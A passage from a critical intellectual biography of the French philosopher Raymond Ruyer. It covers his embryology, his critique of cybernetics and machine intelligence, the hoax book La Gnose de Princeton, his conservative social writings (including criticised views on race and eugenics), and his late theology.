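Biologists now explain much of this self-repair by signals between cells. In frogs and newts, the cells of Spemann's organiser release proteins that block other proteins, called BMPs, which are most active on the belly side. In the embryo's outer layer, cells with little BMP activity become nervous tissue and cells with a lot become skin. The amount of signal each side releases depends on the level around it. When an experimenter removes half of an early frog embryo but leaves the organiser, the levels readjust across the smaller embryo, and it can develop in roughly normal proportions. This account also fits Spemann's two results. The cells of an embryo carry essentially the same genes, and signals affect which ones are active. A young cell can still respond to a new position, but its pattern of gene activity becomes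 stable as it gets older.

In 1952, the year of *Néo-finalisme*, the mathematician Alan Turing published a model in which two chemicals react and spread at different speeds, forming spots or stripes from an almost uniform mixture. The pattern comes from action between neighbouring parts, which Ruyer thought could never produce a true form. In 2022 two groups of experimenters went further, growing mouse stem cells, without egg or sperm, into embryo-like structures with a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain.

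Ruyer could answer that signals are still only invokers and that stem cells, too, draw on the memory of their species. An experiment that Spemann and Oscar Schotté published in 1932 makes this answer harder to defend. They grafted skin from a frog embryo onto the mouth region of a newt embryo, and the graft formed the mouthparts of a tadpole. Signals from the newt led the graft to form mouthparts, but the species of the grafted cells determined what kind. If the memory of the species lies outside space, something in the tissue must still select the right memory, and the genes are the obvious candidate. It is then unclear what the memory would explain that the genes do not.

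### Genes and the unexplained

Vaillant criticizes Ruyer for greatly underrating genetics and for assuming that science could never explain what it had not yet explained. Reynolds and Roffe collect Ruyer's arguments on genetics from *Néo-finalisme* and later works. He argued that a faulty gene can disturb development just as a faulty tool can disturb the building of a house, but that this doesn't show that genes explain development any more than tools explain houses. He allowed that genes might explain why a liver is a cat's rather than a person's, but denied that they could explain why one group of cells becomes a liver and another a tail. He added that even the most dogmatic geneticist would not claim a one-to-one match between genes and the structure of the adult.

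The last point is correct, and Vaillant credits Ruyer with anticipating later criticism of the idea that genes determine everything. The point about livers and tails was fair in the 1950s. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA the year after *Néo-finalisme*, and François Jacob and Jacques Monod did not explain how bacteria switch genes on and off in response to chemicals until 1961. Reynolds and Roffe note that the new biology was not fully part of French research and teaching until the 1970s. But Ruyer still resisted it in a book he wrote in the early 1980s, where he attacked Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene" by asking what interest molecules could have in organising a body. Dawkins meant "selfish" as a metaphor, and by then biologists had a working answer to the question about livers and tails.

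### Piaget's objection

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had trained as a biologist, attacked the *Éléments* on different grounds. He acknowledged the quality of Ruyer's scientific information but rejected the attempt to explain scientific facts by a metaphysics of potential, purpose and mind. Piaget held that only the experimental sciences, not philosophy, can yield genuine knowledge.

Ruyer answered Piaget in a letter of 16 October 1965, which the journal *Philosophie* published in 2021 as *Lettre à Jean Piaget du 16 oct. 1965*. He had stated his general position two years earlier in a self-portrait, which Reynolds and Roffe quote: "Knowledge is scientific or false." He wrote that philosophers had been wrong to claim a subject or a method of their own, and should help to build a single "Science-Philosophy" that could criticise and generalise its own results.

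Piaget's blanket claim about philosophy is too strong, since working out what an experiment implies is partly philosophical work, and Ruyer was often good at it. Piaget's narrower complaint is harder to answer, because Ruyer accepted the standard behind it. If knowledge is either scientific or false, the trans-spatial potential has to be judged against signals and genes as an explanation, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it. Ruyer could attribute an embryo's recovery from injury to the theme, and if the embryo failed to recover, he could say that nothing had properly invoked the theme.

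## Professor at Nancy and critic of cybernetics (1945–1972)

After the war Ruyer returned to the University of Nancy, where he taught philosophy and psychology at the Faculty of Letters until he retired in 1972. Carbou dates his professorship to 1946, while some reference entries give 1947. He held the psychology chair for a time and became a correspondent of the Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, part of the Institut de France. The Sorbonne offered him a post, but he preferred to stay in Lorraine. According to Carbou, people held the refusal against him, and he did not mind.

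Carbou took Ruyer's courses from 1966 to 1969 and remembers perfectly prepared lectures and a kind teacher who had no favourites. Ruyer told his students to learn from the sciences and often returned to the second law of thermodynamics, which he connected with the idea of Creation. Louis Vax, his assistant and later his successor, thought he was probably one of the greatest French philosophers of the century. Both men admired Ruyer, and Carbou's admiration affects his judgement. He writes that no discovery in biology has superseded Ruyer's ideas, which is hard to reconcile with what biologists now know about signals and genes. His stories of neglect are easier to trust, since they don't flatter his teacher. When Yvon Brès arrived as a professor at Nancy in 1967, he admitted that he had read nothing by Ruyer. Ruyer's work received more attention in Switzerland, where Ferdinand Gonseth published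 him in the journal *Dialectica* and Piaget argued with him.

### What cybernetics claimed

According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener took the new science's name from the Greek word for a ship's steersman in the summer of 1947. Cybernetics was to be the science of control and communication in animals and machines.

The central idea of cybernetics was feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. The heating then changes the next measurement. A guided missile likewise corrects its course as its target moves. In 1943 Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow argued that such loops, which engineers call negative feedback, explain how behaviour can aim at a goal. According to Petitpierre (2023), they thought this made the idea of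 intention obsolete. Wiener also attributed ataxia, a loss of coordination, to faulty feedback in the nervous system.

The other idea was information. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a way of measuring it. If a source sends symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per symbol, in bits, is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin gives one bit per toss and a two-headed coin gives none, because the result is certain. The measure ignores meaning, so a page of random letters contains more information than a page of Racine. Wiener's best-known remark on the subject, quoted by Cárdenas-García, Miller and Baluška, is "Information is information, not matter or energy." He treated information as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and held that organisms and self-correcting machines both pick it up from regularities around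 them.

Ruyer had just argued in *Néo-finalisme* that living things really act towards ends. The cyberneticians agreed that goals were a proper subject for science, but thought circuits could produce them. Ruyer answered them with an article in 1952 and then with *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* ("Cybernetics and the origin of information"), which Flammarion published in 1954.

### A message needs a sender

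Ruyer began from Wiener's concession that no operation on a message can add to the information it carries. An amplifier makes a telephone call louder and an error-correcting device can remove noise, but neither adds anything new to the conversation. footnotes2plato's *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* quotes at length from the 2024 English translation, in which Ruyer writes that "reproducing or amplifying a pattern does not increase the information itself".

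He called this the conservation of information and compared it to the rule against perpetual motion. Levers and pulleys only redirect work that somebody puts in, and he thought a computer does the same with information.

Ruyer thought chance could not supply what the machine lacks. Water molecules strike a boat at random speeds, and in principle those behind it could all happen to hit harder than those in front and push it across the ocean, but nobody would rely on this to travel. He thought it equally hopeless to feed static into a telephone line and wait for a sentence to come out at the other end.

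Ruyer argued that if people were machines of the same type as their telephones, they could not create information either, and it would be a mystery how anyone ever had anything to say. Since people do send messages, he concluded that information comes from a conscious being. A speaker starts with a theme, a rough sense of what there is to say, and finds words for it. Ruyer wrote that the speaking "I" is more than a relay but "not an absolute origin". It draws on themes that exist outside space, as the embryo does in his biology.

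Wiener's concession is sound, and a theorem in information theory now supports it. Suppose X is the source, Y the signal received, and Z whatever a device produces from Y without further access to X. Then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does, or I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). If a photograph of a number plate is so blurred that a 3 and an 8 look the same, processing that photograph alone cannot establish which digit it was. But the theorem covers information about a particular source in Shannon's sense, which leaves out meaning, and Ruyer's conclusion is about meaning. He accused the cyberneticians of sliding from one sense of "information" to the other, and he does something similar when he uses a law about signals to argue that machines cannot mean anything.

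Ruyer made the charge of confusion more successfully over the word "order". Wiener had borrowed from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger the idea that a living thing can become more ordered by exporting disorder to its surroundings, as a refrigerator does. Ruyer accepted the physics but denied that it explains an organism, because a crystal is ordered by repeating one arrangement, while an animal consists of different parts that fit together. A single scale from disorder to order does not capture that difference.

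Ruyer still welcomed the machines themselves. He separated "effective cybernetics", the engineering, from "ambitious cybernetics", the philosophy that engineers and their admirers had built on it. He thought the unaided brain was already too weak to handle all the printed material in libraries, and he hoped that automatic machines would relieve it, "just as high-powered machines have begun to liberate human muscles".

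### The car, the lock and the postman

Ruyer's case also rests on a contrast between automatic responses and responses guided by a theme. One of his examples in the 1954 book was a self-driving car. Woodward, one of that book's four translators, quotes his remark that "an automaton could be set up to drive a car" in *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla* (2023). Radar or photoelectric cells would control the steering, and a device that responded to sound would control the speed. Each signal would produce its own adjustment.

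Ruyer then imagined a car with a single button marked "Maximum speed according to the circumstances". He thought that engineers could get closer to such a car but would have great difficulty building it. A driver who wants to get home deals with whatever turns up, such as a flooded road or a wandering cow, with that aim in mind, and may end up leaving the car and walking. The automaton, however, has only the connections somebody has given it.

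Ruyer's distinction between framed and framing activity comes from the same thought. Blanchard (2016), in *Ruyer et le transhumanisme*, explains that a feedback device can keep to a norm but works step by step and cannot survey itself so as to aim at the norm. The device circulates information it has received. A person does the framing, for example by choosing the temperature on a thermostat.

Ruyer took up the contrast again in a 1964 book, *L'animal, l'homme, la fonction symbolique* ("Animal, man and the symbolic function"). Petitpierre illustrates it with a knee that jerks under a doctor's hammer and a dog that flees a kick by any means it has, whether running, jumping or swimming. Ruyer's own evidence was that insects that lose several legs at once start walking on the rest with a new coordination. That evidence no longer separates animals from machines. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues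 reported that a six-legged robot found a new way of walking within about two minutes of damage to a leg, by trying gaits from a large repertoire it had built up in simulation.

In a short conference paper, *La lecture et ses implications*, Ruyer (1966) compared a translating machine to the lock of a safe, which opens only if the whole sequence of letters is right. A postman reads "Meurte-et-Moselle" without hesitation, although the department around Nancy is spelt "Meurthe-et-Moselle". According to Ruyer, the machine would reject the misspelt name because it matched nothing it had stored. This reasonably described a machine that looked words up in a list, but it does not fit present language models, which handle misspelt words easily.

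Ruyer's deeper reason for the contrast was absolute survey, the immediate presence of a field to itself, which he had found in the experience of seeing a table. Shuffling a pack of cards makes it more disordered, but someone who sees the shuffled cards spread face up on a table sees each card in its place and can easily put the pack back in order. Ruyer inferred that consciousness is already "order in spite of disorder", and that reading can to some extent escape the law that disorder increases.

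The physics here is doubtful, because the person sorting the cards uses energy and gives off heat, so the total disorder still rises. A computer with a camera and a mechanical arm can also sort the pack, by keeping a list of where each card lies. Ruyer would say that the cards are not present together for the computer, and he may be right, but the sorting doesn't show it. The example describes what seeing the cards is like but doesn't identify anything that only a conscious being can do with them.

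### Learning machines

Most of the machines that Ruyer knew followed instructions or corrected themselves against a fixed setting. A machine that learns seems to extract information that no designer put in. Blanchard mentions the program that beat a master of the board game Go using deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. In 2017 its developers introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and became stronger than every earlier version by playing against itself. The developers could not have supplied its strategies, because nobody knew them.

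Footnotes2plato defends Ruyer by calling language models relays of unprecedented power. Living people wrote the models' training texts, and footnotes2plato adds that models deteriorate when they train on their own output. This does happen when nothing checks the output, but AlphaGo Zero improved by training on games it played against itself, because the rules of Go determined who won each game.

A defender of Ruyer might say that the program created nothing because the best strategies were already implicit in the rules. But by that standard Euclid created no information either, since the theorems of geometry are implicit in its axioms. The defender could instead say that the program's discoveries have no meaning for the program. That may be true, but it requires an argument about consciousness, in which the conservation of information plays no part.

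Ruyer argued in 1966 that a poem made by a machine gets its meaning from being read, and that "the reader is here the true author". This argument works well for a poem that people can interpret in many ways, but less well for a proof or a chess move, which is right or wrong whoever looks at it.

Those who have worked most closely on the book agree that some of it has dated. Woodward notes that Ruyer found it hard to imagine machines doing well at crosswords, translation or chess. As of late 2026, AI systems do well at all three, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2023, when Woodward thought that Ruyer's car example had held up better because Tesla drivers still had to keep their hands on the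 wheel.

Woodward finds the idea of framing as relevant as ever. In the 1954 book, Ruyer ridiculed people who expected that cars would eventually explore the countryside by themselves and decide which roads were scenic. He called such fears "entirely childish" and wrote that "Something transcendent, in man and beyond man, will always frame his industrial machines." Image-recognition software could now pick out the scenic roads, but Woodward thinks only a car that went for a drive because it enjoyed the view would prove Ruyer wrong. When about twenty driverless taxis gathered at a San Francisco intersection for no apparent reason, nobody supposed they had gone there for pleasure.

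Ruyer's argument about framing has lasted better than the rest of his case because it concerns who has purposes, not who performs well. Its weakness is that, on his own account, something frames human beings too. Their themes come from beyond them, and their brains formed before they had any intentions. If people can still want things, having a designer cannot be what stops a machine from wanting them. Ruyer then has to rely on his older claim that a machine is an aggregate. Even that does not rule out a conscious artificial being, because he claimed in the 1930s that a complete copy of a living body's connections would be conscious. Gagnon (2016), in *Ruyer, la pensée de l’espace et la métaphore fondatrice de la connaissance*, reports the commentator Laurent Meslet's view that, strictly speaking, Ruyer never gave up this claim. If so, his objection would apply only to machines that people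 assemble from outside, part by part.

Gagnon (2024), in *Ruyer and His Elements Towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination*, a review of the translation, accepts that machines can help people search through more data than anyone could inspect, and can explore without a fixed end. Gagnon doubts that they can start a search for knowledge of their own, because the symbols they handle have no significance for them. Gagnon also has reservations about Ruyer. In a passage in the first edition, Ruyer wrote that the organisation of the early universe carried no information significant for its future. This seemed to imply that the world could not sustain order until human beings supplied it, an odd position for someone who thought atoms and embryos form themselves. Ruyer dropped the passage from the revised edition of 1967, and the translators restored it in brackets. François Bonsack criticised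 the idea that information originates only with humans at a symposium at Royaumont in 1965, and Gagnon partly agrees with the criticism.

Alix Veilhan has suggested that Ruyer was pursuing his own project more than he was engaging with Wiener and Shannon. Gagnon thinks this is not quite fair to the 1954 book, where Ruyer found questions that information theorists had left open. But Ruyer certainly had a project of his own. In his 1963 self-portrait, he wrote that the analysis of automata and the criticism of information theory might offer the most lasting hope of "something like a new theology".

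### The later Nancy books

In *La genèse des formes vivantes* ("The genesis of living forms", 1958), Ruyer returned to the question of how organisms get their shapes and again rejected attempts to derive them from mechanics alone. In *L'animal, l'homme, la fonction symbolique* he argued that the human cortex resembles a colony of amoebas more than a complicated machine, since its tissue has kept the ability to form new connections. Petitpierre observes that this brings back something like Descartes's division between mind and body, with the cortex in place of the soul and the rest of the body as its machine. Ruyer continued to argue that machines can only assist conscious beings in *Paradoxes de la conscience et limites de l'automatisme* ("Paradoxes of consciousness and limits of automatism"). Woodward correctly dates this book to 1966, though Monoskop's *Raymond Ruyer* gives 1960.

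### His readers among philosophers

Georges Canguilhem, the philosopher and historian of biology, was among the first to take notice. In a 1947 article on the state of biological philosophy in France, he stressed the originality of the *Éléments de psycho-biologie*, but according to Gagnon he also wondered whether Ruyer's method was more than a return to analogy. The question was shrewd, because Ruyer's case for the trans-spatial relied heavily on comparing embryos to melodies and memories.

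Ruyer had attacked Merleau-Ponty's account of the organism as a melody. Merleau-Ponty discussed Ruyer's work in his lectures on nature at the Collège de France in the later 1950s. He used its material on embryos and instinct but did not accept the idea of a theme that exists apart from the living body.

Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology, considered Ruyer's work on cybernetics indispensable but had a higher opinion of machines than Ruyer did. In 1958 Ruyer published an article on the limits of human progress, arguing that the acceleration of industry was a passing explosion that would level off. Simondon replied the following year. Gagnon finds the core of Simondon's reply in the idea of concretisation, the process by which the parts of a machine come to depend on one another as its design matures. In an early engine, for example, the cooling fins are a separate addition to the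 cylinder, while in a later one they also stiffen it. Simondon did not conclude that engines are conscious, but the later engine is no longer quite the loose collection of parts that Ruyer had in mind when he classed machines with sand heaps.

Gilles Deleuze took the most from Ruyer. In *Différence et répétition* (1968) he used Ruyer's embryology to describe how individuals form, and in his 1988 book on Leibniz he called Ruyer the latest of Leibniz's great disciples. In *Qu'est-ce que la philosophie?* (1991), he and Félix Guattari used Ruyer's idea of absolute survey to describe both what a concept is and how a brain thinks. Deleuze made much less use of Ruyer's God or of the eternal values that Ruyer thought organisms realise.

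## Social criticism and La Gnose de Princeton (1969–1987)

Ruyer's first book to attract notice outside philosophy was *Éloge de la société de consommation* ("In praise of the consumer society", 1969). Raymond Aron, a liberal sociologist and a leading French critic of Marxist intellectuals, published it in a series he edited, as he did *Les nuisances idéologiques* ("Ideological nuisances", 1972) and *Les nourritures psychiques* ("Psychic foods", 1975).

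Ruyer aimed the first two books at the left-wing thought of the years around May 1968, when student occupations and a general strike paralysed France for several weeks. Students also occupied lecture halls in Nancy, where, according to Carbou, Ruyer was one of the professors who spent nights in the faculty to help the dean protect the buildings.

### In praise of consumption

The protesters complained that advertising manufactured needs, and that people who worked all their lives to satisfy those needs became "alienated", or strangers to themselves. Ruyer thought this was an old revolt in new words, since people have always tried to escape the hard necessity of economic life through magic, religion, art, drugs, politics or war. He credited the modern economy with lifting almost the whole northern hemisphere out of poverty, and denied that it had crushed the poor at home or abroad to do so.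 That denial is hard to reconcile with his admission that exploitation was real in the nineteenth century.

Ruyer was impatient with talk of alienation. He accepted that a dishonest trader can cheat a customer, but argued that "being cheated and robbed is not being alienated". He thought political passions alienated people far more than shopping did.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that large firms impose their products on consumers. Ruyer answered with Engel's law, which a German statistician described in 1857. As a household's income rises, it spends a smaller share on food and a larger share on things like travel, leisure and education. Ruyer saw this as people buying more of what they liked once they could afford it, not as forced consumption. But Engel's law describes what people spend money on, not where their wants come from, so Galbraith could accept it and still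 hold that firms shape those wants. Ruyer did concede that a poor person seems poorer in a rich society than in a poor one, and that the inequality then looks more unjust.

He also used cybernetics to argue against central planning. When a good runs short, its price rises, which puts off some buyers and brings in new sellers, so a market already works by feedback. He concluded that communist economists who took up cybernetics were condemning their own system without noticing.

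The liveliest part of the book is a satire on the "new clerics", people in politics, culture and administration who live by their skill with words and look down on those who produce things. Ruyer compared them to the nobles of seventeenth-century Spain, who in his account ruined the country by preferring honour to trade.

The journal *Esprit* gave much of its December 1969 issue to the subject. Its director, Jean-Marie Domenach, enjoyed the satire and agreed that advertisers cannot make people swallow just anything. But he objected that consumer society degrades people by exploiting their envy, that it widens the gap between rich and poor countries, and that its technology works against nature in ways that endanger human survival. The last objection has held up best, and by 1977 Ruyer himself was predicting that industrial civilisation would run out of energy.

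### Ideologies

In 1950 Ruyer had defined an ideology as a pseudo-theory that is really a weapon. In *Les nuisances idéologiques* he argued that economics, politics, religion, art and science each have their own norm. A firm, for example, cannot keep spending more to make a thing than the thing is worth, and a state cannot be both secure and anarchic. Ideologists go wrong, he thought, by ignoring these norms or applying one where another belongs. He held that trying to change human nature would cause suffering but was not absurd, whereas trying to abolish the norms was both absurd and catastrophic.

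Ruyer's account of crowds came from his metaphysics of aggregates. He described fashions, riots and ideological enthusiasms as statistical events that no member of the crowd intends. He compared solid institutions to a vault, which stands because its stones press against each other as their weight pulls them down. His two best examples were experimental science and the market, which both make use of rivalry.

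Some of his norms are little more than arithmetic, such as the rule that a firm should not spend too much. Others are customs that people can reasonably dispute, such as how schools or marriages should work, and Ruyer moved too easily from the first kind to the second. Vaillant similarly writes that a healthy warning against simple ideas became hostility to any challenge to the traditional order.

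Ruyer was a conservative and an anti-Marxist, but never a party activist. In *Le sceptique résolu* ("The resolute sceptic", 1979) he advised the right not to base its case on natural inequality, although he believed in it. He thought that when the left claimed that history was on its side, the right should reply that the impossible never happens, because a society that breaks the conditions of its own stability will collapse. That argument is true, but it doesn't show which reforms are impossible.

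### The invented scientists

By the time he retired in 1972, Ruyer had published most of his philosophy, but few people had read it. Fabrice Colonna, who wrote a 2007 study of him that Carbou quotes, thinks Ruyer decided to force the public to pay attention. Readers were buying books about fringe science and about reconciling science with faith, so he wrote one that seemed to offer what they wanted.

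*La Gnose de Princeton* ("The Gnosis of Princeton", 1974), subtitled "scientists in search of a religion", is written as a report on a discreet circle of American physicists and biologists, all of whom Ruyer invented. He claimed to have met some of them in London at a banquet in honour of Samuel Butler. He placed them at Princeton because of its Institute for Advanced Study, where Albert Einstein, Kurt Gödel and John von Neumann had worked. He made Butler their main inspiration and the English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead their forerunner.

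The circle's doctrine was also Ruyer's own. Its members hold that mind is the only stuff of the universe, distinguish true forms from aggregates, and explain consciousness by absolute survey. For several pages on physics, Ruyer reused an article he had published under his own name in 1966, in which he argued that an observation is an event in the universe, so the observer takes part in what happens.

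Ruyer had played such tricks before. Louis Vax, his successor at Nancy, recalled that when the journal *Critique* asked Ruyer for a short bibliography for an article, Ruyer invented the authors and titles. Nobody noticed, which Ruyer took as proof that philosophers hardly read one another.

In La Gnose de Princeton, Ruyer used "gnosis" loosely, for knowledge that few people share and that brings a sort of intellectual salvation. The book is not gnostic in the historical sense. The Gnostics of the early Christian centuries typically regarded the material world as evil, or as the botched work of a lesser god, and sought secret knowledge that would free them from it. Ruyer accepted the world and denied that mystical illumination could reveal anything. But he borrowed much of the book's vocabulary from New Age esotericism and Eastern spirituality, which partly excuses the readers who misunderstood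 him.

### The reception

Smith calls *La Gnose de Princeton* an immediate best-seller but gives no sales figure. Colonna reports a modest figure of several thousand copies sold in a few weeks. An enlarged edition followed in 1977.

The press was mostly enthusiastic. François Russo, director of the journal *Études*, wrote that science and religion had met again for the first time in a long while. The economist Jean Fourastié, in *L'Express*, found the book difficult but typical of its time, and René Alleau, in *La Quinzaine littéraire*, called it a major contribution to the history of modern scientific philosophy. Pierre Debray-Ritzen, in *Le Figaro*, found it fascinating and exceptional. The regional newspaper *L'Est Républicain* took notice of Ruyer, calling him the "Sage of Nancy".

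On the left, Roger Dadoun objected to the scientists' indifference to politics. He compared them to cats mewing on the roof of the world while American bombers massacred people in the Third World. Ruyer had invented the scientists, but he shared their indifference. In *L'art d'être toujours content* ("The art of always being content", 1978), which continued the fiction, he advised readers to prefer passivity to political activity. Dadoun's objection does not bear on whether the metaphysics is true.

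Praise from Louis Pauwels did Ruyer more harm. Pauwels said that *La Gnose de Princeton* could pass for a sequel to *Le Matin des magiciens* ("The morning of the magicians", 1960), the best-seller he had written with Jacques Bergier about telepathy, mutants and the supposed occult origins of Nazism. Pauwels and Bergier called their outlook "fantastic realism", which *L’occultisme, une étrange passion française* explains as the idea that no break separates reality from what people usually dismiss as paranormal. In a 1962 article, Ruyer had called *Le Matin des magiciens* amusing but "speculatively not very honest", and complained that it used distorted facts and pseudo-scientific theories for a moment's shock. He also rejected telepathy and parapsychology outright.

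In *Les sirènes de l'irrationnel* ("The sirens of the irrational", 1991), Dominique Terré-Fornacciari nevertheless discussed Ruyer alongside telepathy and Fritjof Capra's *The Tao of Physics*, a popular book that likened modern physics to Eastern mysticism. Her subject was how rational and irrational thought support each other, and she accused the Princeton circle of looking for a kinship between science and mysticism. Carbou replies that Ruyer never believed in one and that Terré-Fornacciari knew none of his work except *La Gnose de Princeton*. This is a good defence of Ruyer as a philosopher, but it defends the book less well because Ruyer wrote it for readers who did not know his other work.

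Colonna defends *La Gnose de Princeton* as a serious hoax. He argues that Ruyer committed no intellectual fraud and barely hid what he was doing, because anyone familiar with his earlier work would recognise the ideas at once. Colonna grants that the book treats current physics offhandedly, that much of it is deliberately bad popular science, and that one can blame Ruyer for caricaturing his own thought to spread it. He also says that the book does not work as an introduction to Ruyer, since readers need to know his philosophy already to profit from it.

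These last two points weaken the defence. If only people who knew Ruyer's work could see through the fiction, it deceived the public he was trying to reach. It also gave readers a false reason to take panpsychism seriously, the belief that leading physicists had privately accepted it. The fiction does not weaken the arguments themselves, but Ruyer had already published them more carefully in *Néo-finalisme*.

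### The next hundred centuries

Ruyer wrote about the circle again in *Les cent prochains siècles* ("The next hundred centuries", 1977), where he called it the "New American Gnosis" and said that it had spread well beyond Princeton. At seventy-five, he returned to the long-term future of humanity, the subject of his thesis on Cournot.

Ruyer argued that conquering time is harder than conquering space. Engineers can reach the Moon by calculation, but a people lasts only if it has descendants, and nobody can control them from a distance. He thought that rational, technical civilisation tends to destroy itself because it makes people comfortable, attached to the present and unwilling to have children. A people that wanted to last would need habits close to instinct, which clever people would mistake for stupidity.

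Ruyer held that planners could not manage humanity either, because whoever domesticates a species must stand outside it. Humanity would therefore always be a wild species. He expected populations to swing between two limits. He named the upper one after Thomas Malthus, who had argued that population presses on the food supply, and the lower one after Gregory Pincus, who helped develop the contraceptive pill. He predicted an energy crisis within two centuries, then racial wars, and then large empires held together by strong shared beliefs. He thought people would look back on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as a golden age whose only drawback was "slight pollution". He gave the Chinese the best chance of lasting.

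The philosopher Jean Brun, who liked Ruyer, teased him for announcing that only the societies that managed to survive would survive. Ruyer had anticipated the objection and replied that fitness to survive is a real trait, distinct from survival itself. But he would then have to say how to recognise the trait beforehand, and his main example, China, quickly went wrong. Its population has been shrinking since 2022. Birth rates have fallen in most industrialising countries, which supports his claim that modern life discourages large families but suggests that the cause is how people live rather than which people they are.

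### Race, heredity and women

Vaillant calls some of Ruyer's writing from this period the darkest pages of his work, and parts of it indefensible. He lists Ruyer's defence of certain forms of eugenics, his racist belief that each people has its own "psycho-biology", and his claim that the sexes have naturally different roles, which he derived from a specifically female psycho-biology. Vaillant does not tie these views to particular books, but Carbou's quotations show where Ruyer expressed much of this thinking.

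In *Les nuisances idéologiques*, which deals with eugenics and racism together, Ruyer wrote that history refutes racist ideology but not the importance of the biological quality of individuals in a population. In 1977 he suggested that civilisation may always be dysgenic, meaning it worsens a population's heredity. These are the premises of eugenics, but the passages Carbou quotes contain no programme of selective breeding, and Ruyer's claim that humanity cannot domesticate itself counts against such a programme.

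In 1972 Ruyer accused the French and British governments of creating a racial problem by "uprooting" Black people and Arabs, and he called antiracism racism in reverse. In 1977 he wrote that too many immigrants would impose their own ways or refuse to assimilate, and that the United States would not remain itself once Anglo-Saxons were a small minority.

Ruyer's main argument was a thought experiment from the psychologist William McDougall, in which a demon secretly exchanges all the newborn babies of France and China. Ruyer agreed that the children would grow up with the language and institutions of their new country, but he thought it improbable that the exchange would make no difference in the long run. This is a guess, and he gave no evidence that any later difference would come from heredity.

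In the same book Ruyer predicted that future religions would rest on "vital" feelings, with women as the guardians of spiritual power. He had first proposed this idea in a 1949 article on matriarchy. He contrasted it with Simone de Beauvoir's feminism, whose liberations he considered illusory. He meant this as praise of women, but he still assigned them a role based on their biology.

Ruyer's late work appealed to the Nouvelle droite ("New Right"), the movement around the writer Alain de Benoist, which valued his pantheism and his defence of differences between peoples. Vaillant describes the connection as late and limited. Copernic, a publisher close to the movement, also brought out Ruyer's 1977 book on Butler's theory that a young woman wrote the *Odyssey*.

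Vaillant doubts that these views contaminate the whole philosophy, but he thinks they reveal a weakness in it. Ruyer treated each individual as another realisation of a general norm, and so had trouble describing relations between individuals except as disturbance or domination. Carbou is much less critical. He calls the passages on immigration prescient and denies that Ruyer was a reactionary. When Roland Quilliot remarked on the book's very pronounced conservatism, Carbou accused him of having read only the back cover. Yet Carbou also maintains that Ruyer's theory of values connects his philosophy to his social criticism. If he is right, the two are harder to separate.

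Ruyer's racial claims do not follow from his metaphysics. The trans-spatial theme that guides an embryo belongs to its species, and all humans are one species. He defined a people as a population that a culture has made homogeneous, and this definition gives a people no separate hereditary mind. His views on women and the family owe more to his philosophy, because he believed in absolute norms and readily found them in long-lasting customs.

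### The silent God

*Le sceptique résolu*, his last book of social criticism, closes with a "Hymn to Zeus". In it, Ruyer thanks the god for letting him live, and for letting him die in due course with no last judgement, reward or punishment. By then he had gone back to theology. Gagnon describes a theology for the age of science as the project dearest to him. Ruyer had published *Dieu des religions, Dieu de la science* ("God of religions, God of science") in 1970.

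Ruyer wrote his final synthesis, *L'embryogenèse du monde et le Dieu silencieux* ("The embryogenesis of the world and the silent God"), between 1981 and 1983. It was still unpublished when he died in 1987. Colonna edited it for publication in 2013, and Gagnon (2014), in *Le dernier état d’un finalisme contemporain*, ranks it as a major work.

According to Vaillant, the title expresses the idea of a God with two sides, which owes something to Butler's *God the Known and God the Unknown*. One side is the sum of all beings working to realise themselves. It is fragile, succeeding in some lines of life and failing in others. The other is the source of every possibility and value those beings try to realise. It always escapes human understanding and does not listen to prayers. Ruyer did not claim to have proved any of this, since he thought a metaphysician could offer at most a "coherent myth".

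Ruyer was more certain that atheism is impossible, and that people who profess it are only using words. But his God makes no promises, gives no commands and answers nobody. Many atheists deny only a God who does these things, so they could accept most of what Ruyer says about his God without changing their minds about religion. They would be more likely to object to his older claim that values and themes exist before anything realises them.
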